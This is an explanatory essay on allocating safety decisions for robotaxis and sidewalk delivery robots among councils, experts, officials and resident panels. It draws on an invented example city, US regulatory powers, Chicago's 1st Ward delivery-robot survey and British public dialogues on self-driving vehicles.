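# Combining Public Participation and Expert Authority in Safety Decisions About Autonomous Robots

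## The safety decisions a robot fleet raises and who could take them

A high-stakes autonomous robot is a machine that moves or acts in the physical world without a person directing each action, and whose failure can kill or seriously injure someone. Driverless taxis (robotaxis) and driverless trucks, both already on American roads, meet this definition. A robot vacuum cleaner does not, because it can do little harm, and neither does a tower crane, because a person controls it. The operator is the company or body that runs a fleet of such robots and is responsible for it.

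Someone has to decide how safe the robots in a fleet must be, who checks them, and who can order them off the road immediately. Engineers know things about the robots that most voters do not, but they cannot accept a risk on behalf of the pedestrians who bear it. The problem is to work out which decisions need technical authority, which need public consent, and how to combine the two when a decision needs both.

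Recent failures show how varied the decisions are. In Austin, Texas, driverless cars from Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo illegally passed school buses, stopped inside a railway crossing gate and blocked emergency vehicles during a mass shooting, according to Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws*. A car that passes a stopped school bus needs new software, and until it is ready somebody must decide whether the fleet may run during school hours. For the car at the crossing, the question is whether it should have been on that road at all. When a car blocks an ambulance, the urgent question is who can order it to move.

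### The decisions, in an example city

An invented city of 400,000 residents has an elected council of 13 members and a fleet of 100 driverless taxis. The taxis drive 6 million miles a year, which is 60,000 miles per car and about 16,400 miles a day across the fleet. There is only one taxi for every 4,000 residents, so many people will encounter the taxis mainly on the road rather than as passengers. The fleet raises at least nine safety decisions.

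| Decision | The question in the example city |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | How many injuries a year from 6 million miles of driving will the city tolerate, and compared with what? |
| Who may bear the risk | May it fall more heavily on pedestrians than on passengers, or on one district more than another? |
| Whether the evidence meets the standard | Do the test results and crash records show that the fleet is as safe as the city requires? |
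| Where and when the robots may run | Which streets, hours, speeds and weather does the approval cover? |
| Software changes | Which updates may the operator install on all 100 cars without asking anyone? |
| Emergency stop | Must one car, or the whole fleet, stop now? |
| Repair | What must the operator fix, on which cars, and by when? |
| Restart | What must the operator show before stopped cars return to the street? |
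| Compensation | Who pays an injured person, and who has to prove what? |

A robot's operating domain is the places, speeds, weather conditions and tasks for which it is approved. Software changes deserve a separate line because a bad update can reach all 100 cars overnight, whereas a taxi driver's bad habit stays with that driver.

Some of these decisions depend on others. A standard has to be set before anyone can judge whether the evidence meets it, and a sensible condition for restarting the cars depends on why they stopped. Even decisions that look administrative can be contested. In Ohio, a bill would require companies that run driverless rides to carry $1 million of insurance. In News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio lawmakers push to get ahead of driverless car regulations*, an injury lawyer says that the bill could leave victims having to prove a flaw in the car's design, and that owners or manufacturers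 should be liable automatically. Deciding who must prove fault also determines who bears the loss when neither side can prove its case.

### The means of deciding

Open participation is any procedure in which people without an official role can contribute views or evidence to a decision. Hearings and written consultations are the familiar forms. A mini-public is a more demanding form, in which a group of residents chosen by lottery hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations.

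Voting turns many preferences into one result. The voters may be residents or councillors acting for them. Voting can also mean combining many people's answers to moral dilemmas into a rule for the robot's software. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose rules and votes run as programs on a blockchain. Its voters are the holders of governance tokens, tradable digital units that carry votes.

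Expert review is the assessment of safety evidence by people with the technical competence to judge it. They often assess a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Limited authority, or constrained authority, is the power to decide within bounds set in advance, such as a scope, a standard, a duration or conditions. A one-year permit for named streets gives limited authority to an operator, and a rule allowing a government official to suspend the fleet for up to three days gives it to the official.

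Central intervention is an order by one authority that overrides operators or local bodies; a suspension is the usual example. A product recall is a formal duty to repair, update or withdraw every unit that has a safety defect. (In some places, voters can also "recall" a politician, which means removing them from office.) Dispute resolution covers the appeals, hearings and lawsuits open to people who think a decision was wrong or who want compensation for harm.

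A real arrangement combines several of these. A council may vote on a standard after a mini-public reports, experts may check the fleet against that standard, and an official with limited authority may stop the cars if they don't meet it.

### Three tests for assigning a decision

Three questions narrow the choice of decision-maker a good deal, though they do not settle it automatically: how fast the decision must be made, whether it depends on values or on facts that need expertise, and who bears the harm if it goes wrong. In the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that no simple set of categories could cover the great variety of risk decisions with confidence, and it recommended that agencies begin with diagnostic questions instead. The three questions above are of that kind.

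**Speed.** A public vote is too slow to decide whether a car should brake, and nobody proposes one. For slower decisions, the city can estimate how many people would be injured while a vote is open. The example city's taxis drive about 49,000 miles during a 72-hour vote. Suppose they injure one person per million miles, an invented rate that is the same for the city's human drivers. The expected number of injuries during the vote is then 0.05, or about a one in twenty chance that somebody gets hurt, and the city can reasonably wait. If a faulty update had made the cars twenty times as dangerous, the expected number over the same three days would be about one.

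The length of a procedure should therefore be compared with the harm that can build up while it runs. Braking has to stay with the car's software because no person or committee can act within a second. A fleet-wide stop may leave minutes or hours, which is enough time for an official on duty to decide but not for 13 councillors. Setting a standard for the whole fleet can take months.

A slow procedure can govern fast decisions if it is used to set the rule beforehand. For routine decisions, which an agency may make thousands of times a year, the National Academies suggest using a broadly based process to design the general procedure. People can then appeal individual decisions, and the public reviews the procedure periodically. When a process will take a long time, the National Academies want agencies to consider the consequences of not deciding and whether an interim measure could reduce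 the risk. In the example city, that might mean running the taxis at lower speeds until the council votes.

The committee also concedes that some parties ask for more analysis or deliberation only to delay a decision. It hopes that including people's main concerns early will make such tactics rarer, and it encourages agencies to experiment with safeguards but doesn't name one that works. Whether the taxis keep running while the council deliberates therefore matters a great deal, because delay helps the operator if they run and the operator's opponents if they stand idle.

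**Facts or values.** Engineers can test whether a car stops in time on a wet road, but whether a city should accept two more injured cyclists a year in exchange for cheap rides at night is a question of values that testing can't settle. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a classic study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) observe that people never accept a risk in the abstract, but choose between options. Because a risk that is tolerable when the alternative is worse may be intolerable when a safer option is available, no single number can define the acceptable risk for a society.

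They then examined three methods that might guide the choice, each of which has a counterpart in the argument over robotaxis. In professional judgement, technical experts devise the solution, as when an experienced engineer signs off a fleet. "Bootstrapping" uses history as a guide. One example is a rule that a robot must drive at least as well as a person, and British law takes this approach, with a careful and competent human driver as the standard. Formal analysis involves modelling the problem and calculating the best option, usually by weighing costs against benefits.

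Fischhoff and colleagues judged the methods on seven criteria, including logical soundness, practicality and political acceptability, and found that none is always a reliable guide. Bootstrapping, for example, can make human drivers the standard for autonomous vehicles. Traffic crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, according to federal road safety agency figures cited in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*. Using that standard treats this many deaths as a fair starting point, and it is doubtful that the public ever agreed to it. Since each method favours certain interests and answers, Fischhoff and colleagues call the choice of method a political decision.

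One objection to this test is that facts and values cannot be cleanly separated. Fischhoff and colleagues largely accept this. They write that trying to separate the two makes debates clearer, but that a clean split is often impossible because people's values shape which facts they look for and their beliefs about the facts shape their values. *Science, Values, & Risk* goes further, arguing that judgement enters a risk assessment at every stage and that even the choice of how to count deaths can make a technology look more or less dangerous.

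Suppose that taxis in the example city injure people half as often per mile as human drivers do. Each taxi drives 60,000 miles a year. If a private car drives 12,000, the average taxi injures two and a half times as many people in a year as the average private car. Both figures are correct. The operator will quote the injury rate per mile, while a resident whose street fills with waiting taxis may care more about the rate per vehicle. Statisticians can't determine which of these rates should matter more.

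The test survives the objection if it is used only to decide who has the final say on each question, not to sort every line of a safety report into fact or value. In the example city, statisticians could first show the council how the fleet would look under each measure. The council would then choose a measure before the year's crash data arrived, and the statisticians would do the counting without interference. The National Academies committee makes a similar but more general recommendation, that analysis and deliberation be combined from the start. Analysis here means rigorous, repeatable methods for answering factual questions, and deliberation means the ways in which people confer, weigh evidence and try to persuade each other. The committee criticises the common practice of inviting public comment only after experts have finished their work.

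The American government proposed a permanent store for nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and spent billions of dollars studying leakage from such stores. According to the National Academies, many Nevadans had a different complaint. Their state had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the nation's nuclear test site, so they objected to taking the waste as well. Better leakage figures could not resolve that objection. Residents can also correct experts on facts. For example, a crossing guard may know where children run into the road, which a self-driving car's map may not show.

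Still, the evidence for combining analysis with deliberation was thin in 1996. The committee relied on case studies, reviews of them and its members' own experience, and admitted that there was little systematic knowledge of what works. Political opposition can also defeat the approach. A California project to rank environmental risks included a wide range of citizens' concerns, but the larger political system overturned its conclusions, partly on the argument that ranking certain risks to human welfare was unscientific.

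A self-driving taxi can harm a cyclist who neither chose it nor rides in it, while the passenger who chose it gets the ride and the operator gets the fare. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, argues that nobody should decide whether a risk is acceptable without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed to it, or judge the risk apart from the technology's benefits. It therefore matters whether the people exposed to the risk also get the benefits. According to the National Academies, one sign of coming controversy is a clear division between people who gain from a decision and people who do not, especially when it follows an existing division such as that between rich and poor. The committee also notes that fairness is among the considerations people often leave out when they define a risk problem.

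For a robot fleet, this means that the people who may get hurt need a say in the decision, directly or through a representative. A body that profits from approval should not be able to grant it alone. The test also affects how large an area the deciding body should cover. A city can deal with a badly placed pick-up point, which endangers only one street. But a defect in the braking software endangers people in every city where the same model runs, and a single council can neither see the whole pattern nor order repairs elsewhere.

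Not everyone at risk needs to take part in every safety decision. The National Academies observed that car safety had improved fairly steadily and that the public had trusted the responsible institutions to manage it, although few citizens understood the technology. The committee warned that areas with little controversy could become contentious later, and robotaxis seem to be an example.

### Two decisions put to the tests

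One decision is how much risk to accept. At the hypothetical rate of one injury per million miles, human drivers covering the fleet's distance would injure six people a year. A standard of "as safe as human drivers" would therefore allow the fleet six injuries a year, and "twice as safe" would allow three.

The council has months to decide, but if the taxis would be twice as safe and replaced driving that people would otherwise do, a year's delay would mean three injuries that the city could have avoided. If the taxis start before the council settles the standard, however, it will come under pressure to let them continue, because the fleet will already have depots, staff and regular customers. Some neighbours of a planned hazardous waste incinerator in East Liverpool, Ohio, feared a similar problem. They thought that waiting for test burns before the definitive risk analysis would let the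 builders spend so much on the plant that the government could no longer refuse it, whatever the analysis showed. An interim standard before the first taxi carries a passenger, with a fixed date for the permanent one, would limit both the delay and the pressure.

This decision depends mainly on values, though facts determine the options. Experts can estimate how many injuries each standard would allow, how certain that estimate is and how a stricter standard would affect fares. They have no special authority on whether three injured pedestrians are worse than six injured passengers. An opinion poll does not settle that question either. Fischhoff and colleagues warn that people may not yet have firm preferences on new and complex matters, so the wording of a question can sway their answers. The same standard can be described as "three injuries avoided" or "three injuries allowed", and whoever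 chooses the wording might well influence the result of a quick poll. This is a reason to let people hear evidence and debate the choice before they vote.

The harm can affect any of the 400,000 residents, as well as visitors, while the operator receives the revenue. A body accountable to the residents should therefore make the decision. In the example city, that body is the council, which should vote after open public participation and with expert advice on record, with seven votes needed for a majority. The operator should give evidence but not vote.

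The speed test gives a very different result for emergency stops, and it separates stopping one car from stopping the whole fleet. A single car must be able to stop itself when its driving system fails. The Ohio bill would require it to pull over or stop safely, a state that engineers call a "minimal risk condition". A stopped car can still be in danger, as the one inside the crossing gate in Austin was. For a fleet-wide stop, a named person on duty should have the power to act without anyone else's approval, because even the quickest council meeting is too slow if the fault is twenty times as dangerous as normal driving.

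In the moment, the questions are mostly factual, such as whether the cars are doing something dangerous and whether they all run the same software. Answering them requires some technical competence, and an official who has to telephone the operator for every answer does not have much power. The decision also involves a value judgement about how many false alarms the city will tolerate. A low threshold for stopping the fleet strands passengers, some of whom may have no other way home, while a high one leaves a dangerous fleet on the road longer. The council can settle that trade-off publicly and in advance.

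Hye Min Park and Fabian Villalobos, researchers at the policy institute RAND, proposed a similar approach in *Reining in the Risks of Robotaxis*, an opinion column in Governing. They suggest regulators and companies that agree on little else could agree on which warning signs to watch, such as crashes per mile compared with those of Uber or Lyft in the same area. They write that the method has been used in water and energy planning but is fairly new to transport. Such rates are meaningful only after many miles, so the official can use them to detect a fleet that is slowly getting worse, but not a problem with last night's update. For that, the official needs a trigger based on single events, such as a car driving past a fire cordon.

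The operator loses revenue when the cars stop, while people on the street are at risk when they keep running, so the two have reasons to err in opposite directions about when to stop the fleet. If only the operator can stop it, the decision rests with the party that loses money by stopping. But the operator often notices a fault first, so both the operator and the official should be able to stop the fleet without the other's consent. The official should have to give reasons afterwards to someone who can overrule a mistake.

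### Who holds these powers in the United States

The body that should take a decision under these tests may lack the legal power to take it. In the United States, federal, state and city governments share power over driverless vehicles. The Regulatory Review explains that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, issues vehicle safety standards, investigates unsafe technology and handles recalls. States regulate licensing, insurance and the rules of the road, while cities manage emergency response and traffic flow.

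State and local governments draw the line in roughly the same place. In an October 2023 joint statement, which appeared in the AASHTO Journal, a publication of the state highway departments, their associations accepted that the federal government is responsible for vehicle design, construction and performance, and claimed operational safety for themselves. They also asked Congress to leave them free to act against "imminent public safety hazards" on their own roads, in the words of the National Governors Association's *State, Territory, and Local Governments Urge Congress to Preserve Roadway Authority*. The line is harder to draw for driverless cars than for ordinary ones because the manufacturer's software does the driving. A rule about how a driverless car behaves at a fire scene is therefore both a traffic rule and a requirement for the vehicle's design.

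The federal government sets design standards and can also waive them. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reported that the robotaxi company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026. States differ widely in how they use their own powers. Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026), an opinion piece, counts 34 different state laws. A state may also split its powers between agencies. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles, which shut down the operator Cruise in 2023, issues permits and regulates vehicle safety, while the Public Utilities Commission oversees commercial passenger services.

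A higher level of government can also take away a lower one's power to regulate, which is called pre-emption. The most important current proposal is the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress. Under the January 2026 draft, no state or city could prohibit "in whole or in part" the sale or introduction of a driverless vehicle if its manufacturer had developed a safety case, according to *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley. Manufacturers could certify their own safety cases. The draft would also stop state and local agencies from demanding crash reports already covered by a new federal database, though it would give them access to the database, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*.

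It is unclear how much authority cities would keep. The same Sidley lawyer, Adam Raviv, thinks the draft may still allow rules for vehicles already in use, according to Smart Cities Dive. Supporters want one national standard to replace the patchwork, but a city with unusual streets or unusually cautious residents could then do less to adapt the rules to them. A House subcommittee passed the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, but earlier versions from 2017 and 2021 never became law. By June, a separate highway bill included provisions on autonomous vehicles, mainly commercial ones such as trucks, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm.

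States can pre-empt cities in the same way. The sponsor of the Ohio bill says a key purpose is to create one set of rules for the whole state instead of letting each city write its own. By contrast, a California state senate bill, SB 915, proposed letting cities and counties set stricter limits than the state agencies had. Washington, D.C., has more power to set its own rules than most cities because its council legislates on matters that states handle elsewhere. A bill before that council would cap autonomous vehicles at 800 across all operators and require a phase of driverless testing before limited passenger service, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*.

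If the example city were American, then, its council could not enact its chosen level of risk on its own. It could not change the federal standards for the vehicle, and its control over streets and hours would depend on its state. Under the SELF DRIVE draft, a local ban on any fleet that injured more than three people a year would be at serious risk of being overridden, while a rule about keeping clear of fire engines would be more likely to survive. Where the council lacked authority, it would have to persuade a higher level of government. In July 2026, for example, San Francisco's leaders backed a bill in Congress for national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

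## Collecting public views that can change a decision

Before asking residents about a robot fleet, a council should know who is likely to answer and what it will do if they say no. Hearings, surveys, mini-publics and standing panels differ greatly on both points.

### Four procedures

In a written comment process with a public hearing, the council publishes a proposal, such as letting the taxis run near schools, and sets a deadline. Anyone may write in or speak at the hearing, usually for a few minutes. Staff then summarise the comments and the council decides. The people who come have heard about the hearing, have the evening free and care a lot, so the operator and its organised opponents are likely to be there. They are good at spotting what a proposal has overlooked, but the council can't tell how many residents share their views. Informal events draw different people, but those people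 are no more typical of residents. When the City of Boston and a robot company held workshops on sidewalk delivery robots at three public libraries, the city heard from dozens of children and a handful of adults.

In an opinion survey, the council chooses whom to ask by drawing a random sample of residents. It settles the wording, writes to everyone in the sample, reminds those who don't reply and publishes the response rate with the results. When anyone can fill in an online form, respondents choose themselves, as they do at a hearing. The Chicago Department of Transportation got 1,457 responses to an open survey in the winter of 2024–25, with the largest numbers from the North Side, the lakefront and the Near West Side. Surveys can also be done in the street. For the Mineta Transportation Institute's *Robots Among Us* (2022), students in San José watched delivery robots for twelve hours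 and also surveyed passers-by. Street surveys reach people who share the sidewalk with the robots and would never look for an online form, but they miss anyone who now avoids the street because of the robots.

For a mini-public, the council invites randomly chosen residents and draws a panel by lot from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the panel resembles the city. The panel then meets over several days. Danish organisers pioneered a similar format, the consensus conference, in the mid-1980s. It brings 12 to 15 citizens together for three days or more, but the organisers select them from applicants. Even with a lottery, people who accept an invitation are probably more interested in public affairs than those who ignore it.

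A standing residents' panel keeps working after the approval. The example city could draw 24 residents by lot for two-year terms and replace half of them each year. The panel would meet six times a year to review the operator's incident reports and residents' complaints, and could call extra meetings when something worried it. If 16 members voted to recommend a pause, the responsible official would have five days to pause the fleet or publish reasons for refusing, and a refusal would go to the next council meeting. The taxis drive about 82,000 miles in five days, so at the usual rate of one injury per million miles, the expected number of injuries is 0.08. A five-day delay is tolerable for a slowly worsening pattern, such as cars that keep blocking wheelchair ramps, but if the fleet suddenly becomes dangerous, the official on duty needs to act without waiting for the panel.

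*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) is a doctoral thesis on the AI systems that cities use to assess and redesign public space. It makes groups called "deliberative cells" the basic unit of oversight and ties their meetings to the municipal calendar. In Mushkani's studies with Montréal residents, structured discussion brought people closer to agreement on some criteria for judging streets, but disagreements remained. He concludes that a city should document such disagreements rather than treat them as noise. If the robot panel votes 16 to 8, the official should therefore receive the minority's reasons along with the result.

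The costs below are rough estimates for the example city. They assume $2 per letter, $100 per member per meeting day and, for the standing panel, a part-time coordinator at $40,000 a year.

| Procedure | Question it suits | Cost | What the council or official must do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment and hearing | What has the proposal overlooked? | $3,000, mostly staff time | Receive the comments, and answer them if a rule requires it |
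| Random-sample survey | How common is a view among people who have heard little evidence? | $8,000 for 2,000 letters and a reminder to each person | Nothing, unless the council has made a promise beforehand |
| Mini-public | What do residents recommend after hearing the evidence? | $70,000 | Vote on each recommendation and give reasons for rejecting any |
| Standing panel | Is the fleet still behaving acceptably? | $55,000 a year | Pause the fleet or refuse in writing |

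The duties in the last two rows exist only if the council writes them into its rules before the panel first meets.

### The survey in Chicago's 1st Ward

In early 2026, an open online survey helped stop two sidewalk delivery robot companies from expanding in part of Chicago. The robots of one company, Coco, travel at only about 5 miles per hour. Delivery robots are much less dangerous than taxis, but they also pose a risk to pedestrians who did not order anything.

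Chicago's city council approved a pilot of sidewalk delivery robots in 2022. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* explained that companies would operate under two-year permits, and that the transportation department would assess whether the robots could work safely without inconveniencing people on the sidewalk. Coco received its licence in November 2024 and a second company, Serve Robotics, launched in September 2025, according to CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots*. By 8 December 2025, more than 2,350 people had signed a petition to pause the pilot and over 350 had submitted incident reports, according to the petition's website, as cited in Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

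Both companies then wanted to cover the whole 1st Ward, which Daniel La Spata represents as alderman, an elected council member. His office had already kept Serve out temporarily. According to Wilkins in *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry*, La Spata held a community meeting with both companies, where residents asked about accessibility, data collection and pedestrian safety. His office then circulated the online survey. On 10 February, La Spata (2026) told residents in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* that 83.7% of respondents from the ward "strongly disagreed" with further expansion. He wrote that neither company would expand, but that Coco could keep its existing area east of Wood Street.

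Wilkins reports roughly 500 responses, while CBS News' *Chicago delivery robot pilot program expansion opposed by majority of Lakeview East* reports more than 750. Chicago had about 2.75 million residents at the 2020 census and has 50 wards of roughly equal population, so the 1st Ward has around 55,000 people. Between 0.9% and 1.4% of them responded.

The 500 respondents chose to answer, and people who dislike the robots had more reason to do so. Without that bias, the small share would not be a problem, because a random sample of 500 people from the ward, all of whom answered, would have a margin of error of only about three percentage points either way. Among the respondents, 83.7% strongly disagreed and 16.3% did not, a ratio of 5.1 to 1. Dividing 5.1 by how many times likelier the strong opponents were to respond gives the ratio for the whole ward. If they were twice as likely, 72% of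 the ward strongly opposed expansion. If they were five times as likely, 51% did, and if they were ten times as likely, 34% did.

With so few responses, a fivefold difference in response rates could easily arise. It would mean that about one in 66 strong opponents answered and about one in 340 of everybody else. Ten times as many responses would cut the margin of error to one point but leave this bias unchanged. One hint that self-selection mattered is that opposition rose to 91%, according to CBS News, when La Spata's office included responses from outside the ward. Someone who fills in a form about another ward's sidewalks is likely to have strong feelings about robots.

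La Spata still had good reasons to act on the result. Supporters could have filled in the same form just as quickly, but few did. The refusal also changed little, because Coco kept its area and the alderman could reconsider if better evidence arrived. A mistaken refusal meant that some residents had to wait for robot deliveries and the companies lost some sales, while a mistaken approval would have put more robots in the way of people who use wheelchairs or can't see well. The city had also set up the pilot partly to find out whether robots inconvenience other sidewalk users, and complaints from pedestrians are evidence about that even if those pedestrians aren't typical.

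The same figures would not justify a citywide ban, or the claim that five in six residents of the ward oppose the robots. La Spata came close to that claim in March 2026, after robots shattered two bus shelters in other wards within a week. He said his constituents had overwhelmingly opposed expansion in a survey, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*. A random-sample survey would have been better evidence of residents' views.

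The survey was not formally binding. City departments issue the permits and set the zones, and the city's 2022 announcement does not mention a veto for aldermen. But Coco told CBS News that, given the results, it would stay within its current operating area.

The pilot continues elsewhere with about 100 robots (GRASP Lab, *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say*). In December 2025, the city added a category for robot complaints to its 311 service line. At the end of August 2026, a group of Coco robots blocked a sidewalk after what the company called a deployment error (ABC7, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Later that year, two class actions accused Coco and Serve of illegally collecting biometric data (CBS News, *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*). Serve has nevertheless expanded into three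 South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents (CBS News, *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side*). The whole pilot ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts.

### Public dialogues on self-driving vehicles

Chicago's survey recorded opinions that people already had. In a dialogue, people receive evidence and have time to consider it before giving their opinions. Governments and universities have organised several dialogues on self-driving vehicles.

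Researchers for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) asked 84 people what they understood by a "careful and competent" driver, the standard in British law. They held six workshops, one for drivers and one for non-drivers in each of Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Participants watched a video, questioned an expert, sorted road scenarios and ranked kinds of safety evidence, and they answered surveys before and after the workshops.

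Most drivers thought that the majority of British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. Accident statistics mainly reinforced what participants already believed. They described good driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of casualty rates. Most found the average driver unacceptable as a standard, and they accepted "careful and competent" only when it was clear that this meant better than average. They wanted the government to set the standard and an independent body to check it, and they distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

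A rule of "as safe as human drivers" in the example city would probably have disappointed most of the British participants. The gap between drivers and non-drivers also suggests that a panel made up mostly of drivers could miss an important view. However, the sample was not representative, and the researchers deliberately gave no percentages. Some of the support also came from how they explained the British standard, using a graph that placed it well above average driving. Parliament had already set that standard in 2024, so the workshops could influence how the government interprets it but could not change it.

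In an earlier and larger British exercise in 2022, 177 people and a further 64 from groups such as teenagers, older people and disabled people took part in three weeks of workshops in Alnwick, Manchester and Taunton, and rode in a self-driving vehicle. The Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) compared them with people who only took a ride, local residents who did neither and a national control group of 4,027. At the start, 11% of the workshop participants said they knew "a fair amount" about the technology, and nobody claimed to know a great deal. Fewer than one in ten opposed introducing it locally. Participants were most impressed to learn that human error plays a part in a high share of collisions, and from then on they broadly took for granted that the vehicles could improve safety.

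That last finding is open to some doubt. The share of crashes involving human error shows how much driving could improve, but not whether a particular machine drives better or makes new mistakes. The participants were also more optimistic about technology than the comparison groups before the workshops began.

Lenhart, Paki and Podolsky (2018), in *Consensus Conference on Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a much smaller project run on a tight budget. As University of Michigan students, they organised three Saturday-morning meetings in Washtenaw County for $1,563. European consensus conferences have typically cost $100,000 to $200,000, and the Jefferson Center, which runs citizen panels, estimated about $60,000 for a five-day local one.

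The students got 40 applications and selected 15 people, of whom 11 came to the first meeting, nine to the second and six to the last. They could pay panellists only $15 per meeting, compared with the usual $100 a day, and they think the low pay made the panel more educated than the county. Nine of the 11 had a degree, compared with a target of six, and seven had a positive attitude to autonomous vehicles, compared with a target of three. The panellists chose which topics the experts should cover, including liability, jobs and privacy. But the experts then sat on a raised stage, and the organisers concluded that future panels needed discussion with experts instead of presentations. The panel wrote an official statement, which local policymakers noticed but had no duty to answer.

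### Engagement that seeks acceptance

*Rejecting acceptance*, a paper on public dialogue about self-driving vehicles, was written by people who took part in two large dialogues. It describes a dominant model in which greater public awareness leads to acceptance and acceptance leads to adoption. The paper argues that this model wrongly treats people as future users of a product rather than as citizens who may want a say in whether and how it arrives, and wrongly presumes that the technology is already well defined. It also argues that dialogue can change how officials think about both the technology and the public, but only if the officials are open to changing their minds.

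*The Great Self-Driving Exploration* partly fits this description. Its aims included finding effective ways to communicate safety information, and one of the partners made the vehicles. But it also asked what role citizens saw for self-driving vehicles in future transport, and some of the answers were inconvenient. Improving public transport was a top priority in all three places. Participants in Manchester doubted that the vehicles offered much beyond what better existing services could provide, such as buses that run later at night. They also expected public ownership, to keep fares affordable. A survey about whether people would ride in the vehicle might have missed these views.

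A clearer case of seeking acceptance comes from Chicago's 6th Ward. Serve Robotics' *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago's 6th Ward* describes how the company handed out free meals from local restaurants while residents met its robots. The alderman welcomed the pilot as overdue investment in the South Side. He may well speak for his ward, but giving residents a free lunch is not a way to find out whether they agree with him.

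People may like robots more after a public dialogue because they learned something true, so a rise in approval does not by itself show that the dialogue was propaganda. A better test is whether the organisers also presented the strongest case against the robots, and whether the authority was still free to refuse the robots.

### Public vetoes or expert control

Supporters of public participation disagree about whether the public's power should grow with the stakes. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) argue that it should. For language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, they propose public comment and hearings for low-risk uses, citizen panels for medium-risk uses and binding co-governance for high-risk uses. Under co-governance, stakeholder groups would share formal authority, including vetoes and access to appeals. For the taxis, this approach might mean a comment period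 for a new pick-up point and a veto for residents' representatives over a new driving system. Sahoo and Chhawacharia's main argument is that affected communities know about harms that audits and simulations miss, and that governments now seek this knowledge only through symbolic consultation.

The opposite view is that experts should have more control when the danger is greater. The worse the possible accident, the more it matters to get the facts right, and rare failures are hard to recognise without training. Engineers, not passengers, judge whether an aircraft wing is strong enough. A public veto can also lead to deaths if it blocks a machine that is safer than what it replaces. The British workshops partly support this view, because participants wanted an independent technical body to assess the evidence, though they did not ask that body or the manufacturers to choose the standard.

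Much of the disagreement disappears if experts keep the final say on facts and the veto covers only whether to expose pedestrians to the fleet. The difficulty is deciding who would hold the veto. Sahoo and Chhawacharia have not tested their scheme, and they admit that they have no clear method for identifying legitimate community representatives, that the scheme may overlook strategic manipulation, and that deliberation may take more resources than organisations have.

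A veto that expires is a reasonable compromise for the example city. Suppose the panel could delay approval for 60 days, until the council voted again. If the taxis would be twice as safe as the driving they replace, a mistaken delay would lead to about half an extra injury on average, compared with three a year under a permanent veto. The panel should not be able to approve a fleet that the experts had rejected, so its worst mistake would be to delay a safe one.

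### Signs that a consultation is failing

Most of these signs are visible from outside, and a resident or journalist can check for them without any technical knowledge.

- The council consults after it has signed an agreement with the operator, or asks only about details such as pick-up points when refusal is no longer possible.
- Nobody publishes a response. Residents can't find out which comments changed the proposal and why the council rejected the others.
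- The operator chooses the speakers or writes the background material.
- Officials quote a percentage from an open online form as if it described the whole city, and don't say how many people answered or how they heard about it.
- The panel shrinks as it goes along and the final report does not mention it.
- The final report contains no disagreement, although the participants came with opposing views.

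A city may also keep holding consultations until it gets the answer it wants. Setting the question and the decision date in advance makes this harder. Residents who want to force the city to respond may need to file a formal protest against the permit, through a separate legal procedure.

### A mini-public for the example city

The council wants the panel's advice on whether the taxis should have to be as safe as human drivers, which would allow six injuries a year, or safer, and whether injuries to people outside the cars should count for more than injuries to passengers. The panel may also recommend having no taxis. It will not judge crash data or inspect software.

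The city writes to 10,000 randomly chosen adults. If 3% volunteer, it can draw 40 members and eight alternates from 300 people. A computer randomly picks one of the possible panels that meet the targets below. The targets come from an invented census, except those for attitudes to robotaxis, which come from an earlier random-sample survey. Washtenaw had no such survey, so it had to guess the targets for attitudes.

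| Characteristic | Places on the panel |
|---|---|
| Gender | 20 women, 20 men |
| Age | 12 aged 18–34, 14 aged 35–54, 14 aged 55 or over |
| District | 8 from each of five districts |
| Education | 16 with a degree, 24 without |
| Driving | 30 drivers, 10 non-drivers |
| Disability that affects travel | 6 with, 34 without |
| Attitude to robotaxis | 12 in favour, 12 undecided, 16 against |

Non-drivers may be the hardest to find. If only a tenth of the volunteers are non-drivers, the city will have 30 to choose from for ten places, which is enough but leaves little room to meet the other targets. The British researchers had trouble recruiting rural non-drivers, partly because of the journey to the workshop, so the city should pay for transport.

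The panel meets on five Saturdays over ten weeks. On the first, members learn how the taxis work and how the city counts injuries. On the second, they hear from the operator, an independent statistician, a cyclists' group and people injured by cars. On the third, experts move between small tables to answer questions. Members compare the options on the fourth day. On the fifth, they write their recommendations and vote on them, and dissenting members' reasons are attached. A committee that includes both supporters and critics of the fleet chooses the speakers.

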